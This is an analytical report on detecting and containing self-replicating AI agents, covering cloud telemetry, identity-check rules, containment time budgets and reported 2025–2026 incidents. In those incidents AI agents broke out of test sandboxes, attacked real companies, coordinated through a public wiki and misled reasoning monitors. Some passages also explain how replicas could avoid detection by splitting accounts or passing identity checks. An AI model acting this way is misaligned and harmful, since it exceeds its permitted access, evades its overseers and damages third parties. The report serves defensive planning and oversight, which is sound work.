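| Record | Network telemetry? | What it might reveal | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | no | one card or company behind several accounts | the details may be stolen or invented |
| Machine types and hours | no | a new account that rents only GPU machines and never stops them | many start-ups do this |
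| Requests to start machines | no | a rented machine that keeps starting others | ordinary software does this to handle more users |
| Flow logs | yes | attacks on outsiders, or steady contact between supposedly unrelated customers | a quiet replica has little unusual traffic |
| GPU load | no | long periods of inference | inference is a common reason to rent a GPU |
| Links between accounts | partly | shared login addresses or machine images | contractors and resellers manage many accounts |
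| Abuse reports | often based on other people's telemetry | complaints about scanning or fraud | victims have to notice and complain |

The log of requests to start machines is probably the most useful of these records for spotting replication. People usually rent servers from an office or home computer. A self-replicating agent starts new machines from machines it already has, so the log would contain a family tree in which one machine starts two, and each of those starts two more. Software that adds servers during busy periods also starts machines automatically, but it normally does so from one central program and removes them when demand falls. If each replica opened a new account before starting its copy, the tree would be split between accounts, and the company would have to link them through payments, images or login addresses.

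GPU measurements are less helpful because researchers have mostly designed them to detect the training of large models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists data that a cloud company could use to classify its customers' work, such as the hours of use it already records for billing. The number of AI chips and how they are connected are strong evidence of what a customer plans to do. Large training jobs also need fast links between servers. A replica of a small model does inference rather than training, and it runs on one server, so it doesn't need those links.

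Training and inference are hard to tell apart. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that low-precision arithmetic distinguishes AI from most scientific computing. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that precision can reliably separate training from inference, since some companies have trained large models at low precision. It considers checking whether the weights in memory are changing, as they do during training, and estimates that this could be feasible in less than three years.

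Even a perfect test of this kind could not distinguish a replica from a customer's chatbot or coding assistant. To tell them apart, the company would need to know what the model was being used for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem whether the high-level data that cloud companies already collect can show that an inference job involves malicious cyberactivity.

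### Why one company sees only a fragment

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also points out that a customer might split work between several accounts or companies. Each company would then have only part of the evidence, and that part might look ordinary.

Suppose that 1,000 replicas are spread evenly over 20 cloud companies in accounts of five machines each, so that each company has ten of the accounts. Suppose also that every account has a 2 per cent chance each month of being reviewed for some ordinary reason, such as a failed payment or a complaint. About four of the 200 accounts will be reviewed in a month, usually by different companies.

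A reviewer is unlikely to recognise an outbreak from a single odd account, so assume that it takes two. The chance that a given company reviews at least two of its ten accounts in a month is

1 − 0.98^10 − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98^9, or about 1.6 per cent

The chance that this happens at one or more of the 20 companies is 28 per cent. If all 20 pooled their reviews, the chance of having at least two cases in the pool would be 91 per cent, without any better sensors. These numbers are invented, and somebody would still have to see that the cases were connected.

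### Miners and thieves of model access

Criminals already mine cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts, and they steal access to hosted AI models, which security companies call LLMjacking. Both crimes resemble an AI agent copying itself onto rented computers.

Attackers can start using stolen cloud logins within minutes. AWS's *Cryptomining campaign targeting Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* (2025) describes attackers who used stolen logins and had miners running within ten minutes of getting access. They also set the machines to resist deletion, which added a step to the clean-up. The security company Entro deliberately exposed working AWS keys online and reported in 2025 that attackers tried to use them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case. The operator whom hrbrmstr caught with fake passwords tried them within ten seconds.

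*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026), by Sysdig, another security company, describes an intrusion that combined both kinds of abuse. The attacker found a login in publicly accessible storage and gained administrator rights eight minutes later, then used hosted models at the victim's expense and started a GPU machine. Sysdig believes the attacker had help from a language model. A replicating agent would use a stolen account in much the same way.

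Defenders' times vary much more, because they depend on who is monitoring. Automatic detectors can flag a miner soon after it starts, since miners usually connect to a known group of servers, called a mining pool, and keep the processor busy around the clock. An AI agent doesn't contact a mining pool, and its GPU may be idle while it waits for a command to finish. Even a busy GPU is normal for a customer who rented one. Agents would therefore probably take longer to detect than miners.

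One fraud case shows that someone can pass as an ordinary cloud customer for months. According to the US Department of Justice, Charles Parks used several identities and companies of his own to obtain more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers between January and August 2021. He used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. Both providers had his account details and unpaid bills and asked about his usage, but he persuaded them to give him more capacity and more time to pay. Parks later pleaded guilty.

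Eight months is much longer than any of the doubling times estimated above for Air and colleagues' agents. One case can't establish a typical detection time, and fraud controls may well have improved since 2021. But the companies had noticed Parks long before he stopped. They lacked a reason to cut off a customer who kept giving plausible answers, which language models are also good at doing.

The Parks figures also suggest that mining is a poor way for an agent to pay for rented computers. Parks turned $3.5 million of computing into less than $1 million, which is profitable only for someone who doesn't pay for the computing. For agents that did pay, e would be smaller than c in the growth formula, and their population would shrink.

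### Agents that call a company's model

A hosted-model replicator needs no GPU, so it can run on one of a cloud company's cheapest machines and leave that company little evidence to detect it with. The AI company has far more evidence, because it receives 6 million tokens of text about each attack, using the earlier estimate of 300 requests of 20,000 tokens per target.

The cloud company can stop replicas faster than any other defender by closing the account they use. If this takes ten minutes and the number of replicas doubles every 2.4 hours, that number grows by only about 5 per cent before every replica using the account stops.

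Stolen access complicates this because when each replica uses a different customer's key, the requests appear under the names of legitimate customers, and the company has to separate the agent's requests from theirs. Human thieves, in a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, used stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud and sold the access to others. Microsoft discovered the scheme in July 2024, cancelled the access it had found and took the group to court that December. Cancelling keys is quick, but thieves can steal more as long as customers leave keys exposed.

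A replicator could also move to a model that anyone can download. In Air and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 did this by installing Qwen. Anthropic could close the account behind the original agent, but that would not affect the Qwen copy.

To make the switch, the agent needs machines with GPUs, which cost far more than basic servers. Network sensors and download sites can record the transfer of weights. The new copies may also be much less capable, as Qwen was in those tests.

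AI companies are therefore well placed, for now, to stop agents that depend on the best models, but this advantage will shrink as downloadable models improve. They also have to act before the replicas switch to downloadable models, because afterwards only the cloud companies that rent them machines can shut them down. Some companies also rent out access to downloadable models. An agent that used one of these services would again depend on an account, but there are many such companies, and each would have to close the agent's accounts on its own service.

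### Identity checks for cloud customers

"Know your customer" rules require banks to check who their customers are. Cloud companies in the United States have no equally general duty. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose one, in an executive order about foreign hackers who use American cloud services. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments that September, and the proposed rule appeared in January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

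The rule would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identities of foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses customers logged in from. An investigator looking for replicas would want most of these, particularly the payment details and IP addresses, because they can link accounts that otherwise look unrelated.

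*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim but argued that the rule would be ineffective, create privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive. The competition argument matters here because an agent can rent from whichever company checks its customers least, so a rule for American companies alone might mainly change where the replicas run.

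The proposal did not become a general duty. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A separate part of the proposal, about reporting foreign customers who train large AI models, relied on a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule with a different purpose, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which aims to stop companies based in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes from renting the advanced chips they cannot buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US export controls had not previously barred data centres from offering such customers remote access. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting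 out computing power was not an export. Data centres now have to check who owns and controls their customers.

The rule would rarely affect a replicating agent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough to run 380 replicas of Air and colleagues' largest model. On older A100 chips, an agent could run about 2,400 replicas of Qwen3.6-27B before reaching the threshold. The rule would not cover an agent posing as a company from any other country, however many chips it rented.

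Other proposals have the same difficulty with thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments require identity checks and identity-linked logs for large users, and that cloud companies refuse to rent unverified customers any computing power above the threshold. This would make large rentals traceable, but an agent that needs one GPU per replica could stay below any threshold meant for people who train large models. Lowering the threshold to one GPU would cover a very large number of students and small businesses.

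It is also unclear how well identity checks would work against an AI agent. Black and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to pass them, but AI has improved a great deal since then, and a person who released an agent could supply the identities. People have deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the indictment of three men connected with the server company Super Micro over an alleged plan to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used dummy servers with copied serial-number labels, and one posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough identity checks as moderately effective for chip exports, but add that they screen buyers before a sale and cannot monitor what happens afterwards.

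Identity checks that an agent can pass may still slow it down by making each account more expensive. Suppose a usable identity costs $500 and covers eight machines, which adds about $62 to the D dollars needed for each new replica. The doubling time would rise from 17 hours to nearly two days for the agents that needed only one day's rent in hand, but only from 21 days to 22 for those that needed a month's rent. The checks would therefore help most against the fastest growth, where defenders most need extra time.

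### Sharing warnings between companies

American law makes it risky for cloud companies to report suspicious customers to the government. It generally prohibits them from giving the government customers' content or records, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

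IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes the bill's other sponsor, John Moolenaar, saying it would require cloud companies to verify their users' identities. But the provision that both sources describe only permits companies to report. It also might not help with a replicating agent, because a company that found one often wouldn't know who had released it, or whether anyone had.

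Sharing information with another cloud company is legally easier than sharing it with the government. The main statute, the Stored Communications Act, allows a company to give private parties account records, though not the contents of communications. The obstacles are more likely to be commercial. Companies promise their customers privacy, they compete with each other, and a false warning could get an innocent business cut off by all its cloud providers at once.

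Avellar and Grunewald also propose auditing how much computing each cloud company provides to each customer, in order to find customers who split a large training job between several companies. They describe the method as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive, and say companies need a platform for sharing the information. Adding up a customer's GPUs across companies works only if the customer uses the same name at each one, so audits meant to find replicas would also have to compare payment details, login addresses and machine images.

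## How real intrusions by AI agents were noticed

AI agents broke into or misused real systems several times in 2025 and 2026. Most were in tests or training at AI companies, and nobody had asked them to attack real outsiders. There is no sign that any of them set up a working copy of itself. The incidents therefore show how people notice an agent that searches, breaks in and coordinates with others, but not whether they would notice one moving its weights. In the most serious case, the largest file whose size is public was 731 megabytes, less than a hundredth the size of Air and colleagues' largest model (119 gigabytes).

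### Alerts from the network

A network alert was the first sign of unauthorized activity by ROME, an agent that a team at Alibaba trained in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments). *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper about its training, reports that the cloud firewall flagged forbidden traffic from the training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic resembling cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary break-in, then traced the traffic to the agent by comparing alert times with the training logs.

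OpenAI also had a network alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it meant to keep off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 26 June 2026 agents took control of an internal server that supplied them with software, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' port sweep. In a port sweep, a machine tries the same port on many others. Detectors could already recognise this kind of scanning in 2004.

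The alert didn't stop the agents. The on-call staff traced the scanning to the hacking test and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but they advised that the test could continue. Hacking tests normally produce scanning, so a harmless explanation was readily available.

A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents had used the server so heavily that it became unavailable. Responders found an administrator account that the agents had created, and replaced the server with a repaired one. The tests resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents were on the internet again.

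OpenAI has since told its staff to pause any activity that sets off a serious alert from its new monitors unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule on 27 June would probably have stopped the test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and ran their first command there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets.

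Hugging Face itself discovered the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that several alerts taken together revealed the attack. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. The agents had been inside for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face might have caught the intrusion sooner. Several monitoring systems produced alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. The attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes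 on any day.

The volume of activity made the alerts harder to interpret. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, nearly 7,700 of them on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. Most did not advance the attack. In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. Failed attempts make an attack hard to reconstruct but should make it easier to notice, because each one is also evidence.

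Traffic records alone would have been weak evidence because the agents exchanged commands and results through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face's own. A program they installed on the workers checked for new commands every five seconds, which comes to about 490 requests a minute if all 41 workers ran it at once. Ordinary monitoring software also connects at regular intervals like this. Flow records were more useful afterwards, when they showed that the agents had not copied one of the internal databases in bulk.

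Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual requests that agents in another hacking test had made to the systems that control accounts and permissions. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

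The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies identified the attacker by comparing records, nine days after the agents first reached Hugging Face's systems. An outbreak across many organisations would require the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale.

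Most of the dates for events inside OpenAI come from the company's own account. METR's independent review (2026) focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how this incident differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that the Morris worm copied itself. OpenAI's agents built what noze calls a self-respawning fleet on eleven of Hugging Face's servers, but those programs only executed commands. The models stayed at OpenAI, which could stop them by ending the tests. In that respect, the agents were more like a replicator that relies on a hosted model than one that carries its own weights.

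### Incidents found in the agents' own logs

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its hacking tests. These transcripts record what an agent wrote and which commands it ran. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the next day. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the search.

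In one of the three incidents, agents in four separate runs attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, an agent that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

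In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It had happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months.

Simple network monitoring in the test environment would probably have caught all four. If a network has no legitimate internet traffic, any connection to an outside address is suspicious, just as any packet reaching a network telescope is. The scan would have been especially easy to spot. Anthropic's later assessment reports that the runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so the agent tried at least four targets a minute on average. Air and colleagues' agents, which did not have to search for targets, tried only one or two an hour.

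One of the Claude agents did set off an outside organisation's defences. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python registry, and PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had downloaded and run it, and the agent used a login from one of them to get into a security company's database. As with the npm worms, the registry was a good place to detect the attack, but the removal did not show that an AI agent had written the package.

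After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in every 1.3 million of the transcripts selected for review.

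An agent's logs also include its own explanation of what it is doing, which can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, but they caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. A flow record contains far less information than a transcript, but it doesn't include the agent's explanation, so it can't mislead a monitor that way.

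OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reached this conclusion in hindsight. Anthropic's result is a reason not to rely on such monitoring alone.

### Evidence left in public

Agents believed to be OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. According to Axios, they used it to trade answers on a timed test. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, dates the first posts to 24 May 2026. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam.

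The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They noticed the moderator's deletions and backed up their pages, copying their messages but not themselves. Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The busiest week therefore had more than 300,000 times as many edits as an average week in that decade. Even so, researchers did not publicly report that AI agents had written the posts until early September, more than three months after the first ones appeared. Network addresses helped identify the source, since about 98.5 per cent of the edits the researchers attributed to agents came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses.

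Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the messaging app Telegram to give orders to an agent running on DeepSeek. The agent exposed the operation by starting a file server in the wrong folder, which made the attacker's target lists, settings and session logs public. Unit 42's researchers found and read them.

Those logs show that an agent with a good source of targets needs to do little scanning. A search engine for internet-connected machines gave it 25,209 systems in China running a program it was targeting, and it probed about 40 addresses. With one decoy per hundred systems, as in the earlier example, 40 random probes would have had about a 33 per cent chance of hitting at least one decoy.

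None of the agent's attempts to break in succeeded, but the attacker manually took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. The recovered session dates from 7 May, and IT Brew dates Unit 42's report to 30 July. OpenAI had already disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign. This supports the expectation that AI companies are well placed to notice agents that use their models. But the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek, so OpenAI could not have stopped the agent by closing that account.

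### What so few cases can show

| Incident | How people discovered it | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (2025) | network alert | cloud firewall | during training |
| OpenAI's internal network (June 2026) | network alert | port sweep | about a day after agents took over a server |
| First three Claude incidents (2026) | agents' own logs | search of transcripts | up to about three months |
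| Fourth Claude incident (January 2026) | agent's own logs | search of transcripts | about seven months |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | victim | combined security alerts | within two and a half days |
| Claude's PyPI package (2026) | outsider | automatic malware checks | about an hour |
| German wiki (May to July 2026) | outsiders | public edits | nine days as spam, over three months as AI |
| DeepSeek agent (May 2026) | outsider | the agent's logs, exposed by mistake | at most 12 weeks after the recovered session |

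Both network alerts came from sensors close to the agents and involved probing of an internal network. No published account describes a discovery by a network telescope or an internet provider. This fits the expectation that internal sensors matter most for detecting agents that don't probe random addresses.

The table is not enough to estimate how often victims notice intrusions. One of three victims (Hugging Face and the two organisations that Anthropic reached) noticed the intrusion. Even if these three were a random sample of victims, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that notice would run from 1 to 91 per cent.

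Most known cases come from tests of AI models, so they are not a random sample. CNN in August and The Indian Express in September 2026 reported that Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, which gave the model internet access by design.

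The table lacks cases that nobody has noticed, and there are probably some. Fortune (2026) quotes Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers who reported on the wiki, saying that later finds on other websites pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report.

The delays in the table are probably also too short, because the known recent incidents are mostly those that people discovered quickly. If an incident began in October 2026 and took seven months to discover, nobody would know about it until May 2027.

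The Claude incidents also came to light because Anthropic had complete transcripts and could search them again months later. Defenders would have no such record of an agent released by a criminal unless the agent exposed its own files, as the DeepSeek agent did. Without the transcripts, the only known response to the four Claude incidents would have been PyPI deleting a Python package as malware.

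## How soon containment must begin

In the incidents of 2025 and 2026, people took between an hour and about seven months to notice what the AI agents had done. The harm from such a delay in an outbreak would depend on how many times the number of replicas doubled before anybody stopped them.

### The time budget

Rearranging the containment formula given at the start shows how long defenders can afford to wait. If N replicas exist when somebody recognises the spread, their number doubles every T, and the limit is L, the response has to take effect within a time

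R = T × log₂(L/N)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between N and L. Growing from one replica to 1,000 takes almost exactly ten doublings, whatever the doubling time.

| What is spreading | Doubling time | Time from one copy to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Code Red | 23 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| Mirai, at first | 75 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| Agents like Qwen3.6-27B, with targets at hand | 2.4 hours | 24 hours |
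| Slower agents | 3 days | 30 days |

Slammer's published doubling time is probably too long, and at 6 seconds it would have needed only a minute.

The last column counts from the first replica, before anyone could have noticed the spread, so defenders always have less time than it shows. With a doubling time of 2.4 hours, they have eight hours left before the limit of 1,000 replicas if they recognise the spread at 100, and 2.4 hours if they recognise it at 500. Accepting a limit of a million replicas instead of 1,000 adds only 24 hours, whereas halving the growth rate doubles the time available at any limit.

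The formula describes average growth, but a real outbreak can grow faster if its first replicas happen to copy themselves quickly. If each replica makes copies at random moments, at a steady average rate, about one outbreak in 20 will grow to more than three times the average size. To keep the other 19 under 1,000 replicas, defenders have to act by the time the average reaches about 330, which gives them 20 hours instead of 24.

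R also ends when the growth stops, which can be long after somebody first acts. ChainDrop, the npm worm of August 2026, had infected about a dozen packages at the first public alarm and was doubling every 35 minutes. To hold it to 100 packages, a response would have had to stop the growth within an hour and 47 minutes. npm began removing infected versions after 22 minutes, but the count still reached 444.

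### When suitable machines run short

A limited supply of machines slows growth, but usually too late to help much. If only S machines can host a replica, reaching the limit L takes about log₂(S/(S − L)) extra doubling times in the logistic model. With 2,000 machines and a limit of 1,000, that is one extra doubling time, or 2.4 hours for the agents in the table. With 1,100 machines, it is about three and a half, or eight hours.

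A scarcity of suitable machines gives defenders much more time if it slows the search for new hosts. In the earlier example, where only one machine in 100 was suitable and each failed attempt took an hour, the doubling time rose to nearly nine days. At that rate, growing from one replica to 1,000 would take about 12 weeks.

Linear growth gives even more time. If the agents gain g machines a day regardless of how many replicas exist, the budget is (L − N)/g days. Guan and colleagues' worm gained about three machines a day, and at that pace it would need 11 months to reach 1,000. But its growth may have been steady because the trials had a fixed supply of computing power, so a defender who extrapolated from the first week could badly overestimate the time left.

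### A simulated quarantine

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out how fast an automatic defence would have to react to contain a worm. They simulated one like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each copy probing ten random addresses a second. They counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95 per cent of runs, the worm had infected no more than 1 per cent of those machines after 24 hours, the minimum time they thought specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure.

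Address blocking and content filtering are two defences against a worm. Address blocking drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, so each new victim must be added to the blocklist. Content filtering drops any packet containing a string typical of the worm, so a single filter works against every copy.

The initial analysis assumed that every machine on the internet took part in containment and received each warning at the same moment. Under that assumption, address blocking contained the worm if it reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering could take almost two hours to react and still contain it.

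The deadline is 20 minutes because a copy of this worm, sending ten probes a second, needed about 12,000 probes to find a victim. If the defence blocks each copy sooner than that, the average copy infects fewer than one other machine and the outbreak dies out. If it reacts later, the worm keeps growing and eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

With content filtering, the worm spreads freely until the filter starts and then stops completely, so the time-budget formula applies. For a worm that starts as a single copy, and allowing for chance in its early spread, the formula gives about two hours and 20 minutes, close to the simulated result.

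Faster worms left very little time to respond. To keep a worm that sent 100 probes a second from infecting more than 10 per cent of vulnerable machines, address blocking had to react within three minutes and content filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to react within two minutes.

**Partial deployment** of filters worked less well than full deployment. Moore and colleagues placed 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected on a map of the internet from July 2001, then simulated content filters on only some networks. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edges of three-quarters of customer networks let the worm infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5 per cent, because those providers also carry other networks' traffic.

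But a fast worm can still spread widely through a few open paths. Filters at the top 100 providers covered nearly 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines. Even if those filters reacted in under a second, a worm that sent 100 probes a second still infected at least 18 per cent of the machines. An AI agent makes far fewer attempts than that worm, so an unblocked path would help it less. A provider's filter would probably not detect the agent, though, because encryption hides the strings used to identify it.

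### Which defence works against agents

When every replica behaves differently, defenders can still use a form of address blocking, but mostly not content filtering. Moore and colleagues point out that if every copy of a worm looked different, a content filter would need a separate entry for each infected machine and would do no better than address blocking. Guan and colleagues' worm comes close to this because it tailors its attacks. Defenders then have to find each replica and cut off its address, machine or account.

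With one attempt an hour and one success in three, a replica of Qwen3.6-27B makes a copy about every three hours. Defenders who cut off replicas one by one will shrink the population only if they reach the average replica within three hours of its start, however early they begin the response. The 24-hour budget applies to a response that stops all growth at once.

Agents do share some resources that defenders can block for many replicas at once. Several replicas may use the same account with an AI company, log in with the same stolen password or download their weights from the same website. Closing the account, changing the password or removing the file then works like a content filter until the replicas find a substitute.

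### How long discovery takes

Companies take far longer than three hours to find intruders. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days in espionage cases and in cases where North Korean IT workers had got themselves hired. The 10-day median that Air and colleagues quote comes from the 2024 edition.

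These figures describe organisations that called in Mandiant, which may not be typical. They also include cases where the intruder announced the break-in, usually to demand a ransom. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, heard from outsiders in 34 per cent, and heard from the attackers in 14 per cent. A replicating agent would have no reason to send a ransom note, so victims might take longer to find the agent.

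On the other hand, an outbreak has many victims, and the first discovery may come from any of them. Suppose that each replica is in a different organisation, that each organisation has the same chance of discovering its replica every day, with a median of 14 days, and that nobody removes anything. If the population doubles every T days, the share of replicas that somebody has discovered settles at

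T/(T + 14)

If the number of replicas doubled every 2.4 hours, organisations would have noticed 0.7 per cent of them at any given time. The first discovery would come at around 140 replicas. Seven hours later there would be 1,000, and only about seven organisations would have noticed anything. If the number doubled every three days, the share noticed would be 18 per cent. The first discovery would come at about six replicas, three weeks before there were 1,000, and some 180 organisations would have noticed by the time the number reached 1,000.

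Finding one replica is also easier than recognising an outbreak, because a company that finds an intruder doesn't know whether others have found the same one. OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to establish that OpenAI's agents were behind the July break-in. In nine days, a population that doubles every three days would double three times, and one that doubles every 2.4 hours would double 90 times.

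Slow responses are already risky against human criminals. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to pass its access to a second group. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, so Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. Following that advice would increase the effort wasted on each false alarm.

### What past takedowns relied on

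Responders have interrupted several large outbreaks without visiting each infected machine. They could do so because the malware depended on something central.

The WannaCry worm first tried to contact an unregistered web address, and stopped if it got an answer. On 12 May 2017, about seven hours after the outbreak began, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address to study the worm's traffic, not knowing that this would stop new copies. Copies that couldn't reach the address carried on, and other people soon released versions without the check. Lasting protection came from Microsoft's patch for the flaw the worm exploited, which had been available for two months.

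Conficker began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, each copy calculated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. Microsoft and other organisations formed the Conficker Working Group in February 2009 to register or block those names before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 domain endings, and the group persuaded registries around the world to block those too.

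The group largely kept the malware's authors from using the infected machines, but it saw its failure to clean up those machines as its biggest shortcoming. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten reported in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected, six years after the group took over the domain names.

BadBox 2.0 ran on more than a million cheap Android devices, mainly television boxes, tablets and projectors, some of which came with the malware preinstalled. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN, Google and others disrupted it, partly by redirecting some of its domain names to servers they controlled. This cut devices off from the operators but left the malware in place. When Google sued the operators that July, it put the number of devices at more than ten million.

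A takedown achieves little if the devices stay vulnerable. The Kimwolf botnet reached television boxes in people's homes through companies that rent out household internet connections. Krebs on Security reported in January 2026 that after one takedown, Kimwolf grew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. It recovered that fast because the boxes were still open to the same attack. Fixing the weakness at the rental companies blocked this route to many boxes at once. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities took action against the servers behind Kimwolf and three other botnets.

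A replicator that carries its own model weights may have no central server to seize and no domain name to redirect. Guan and colleagues note that their worm has no single point of control that could be removed to stop it, because its reasoning is spread over the machines it has captured. They built in containment features, but a criminal would have no reason to do so.

Defenders would still have other measures:

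- **Cleaning machines** removes replicas one at a time. The owner also has to close the flaw and change any stolen passwords.
- **Segmenting networks** means dividing them so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs. It reduces the number of targets within reach of a replica.
- **Blocking downloads** of a model stops replicas that fetch their weights from a public site. It does nothing about replicas that copy the weights directly, as most of Air and colleagues' did.
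- **Closing accounts** can stop rented replicas and those that call a hosted model within minutes, once a company has identified them.

Guan and colleagues also suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses before a hostile agent can use them. If that worked, it would leave fewer machines vulnerable, as automatic updates did for ordinary worms.

### Slowing growth and removing every copy

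Removing replicas more slowly than they multiply slows an outbreak but doesn't end it. If replicas multiply at a rate K and defenders remove each one at an average rate m, the population grows at the rate K − m. At a doubling time of 2.4 hours, K is 0.29 per hour. If the average replica survives for four hours, m is 0.25 per hour and the population doubles every 18 hours. Growing from one replica to 1,000 would then take a week instead of a day.

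If the average replica survives for two hours, m is 0.5 and the population halves about every 3.3 hours. At that rate, reducing 1,000 replicas to one would take about 33 hours. In practice, the last replicas would probably take longest to remove, because they would be on machines that nobody monitors.

If a clean-up removes 999 of 1,000 replicas and then stops, the survivor can restore the population in 24 hours at a doubling time of 2.4 hours, or in 30 days at a doubling time of three days. This delay helps defenders only if they use it to close the route the agents took.

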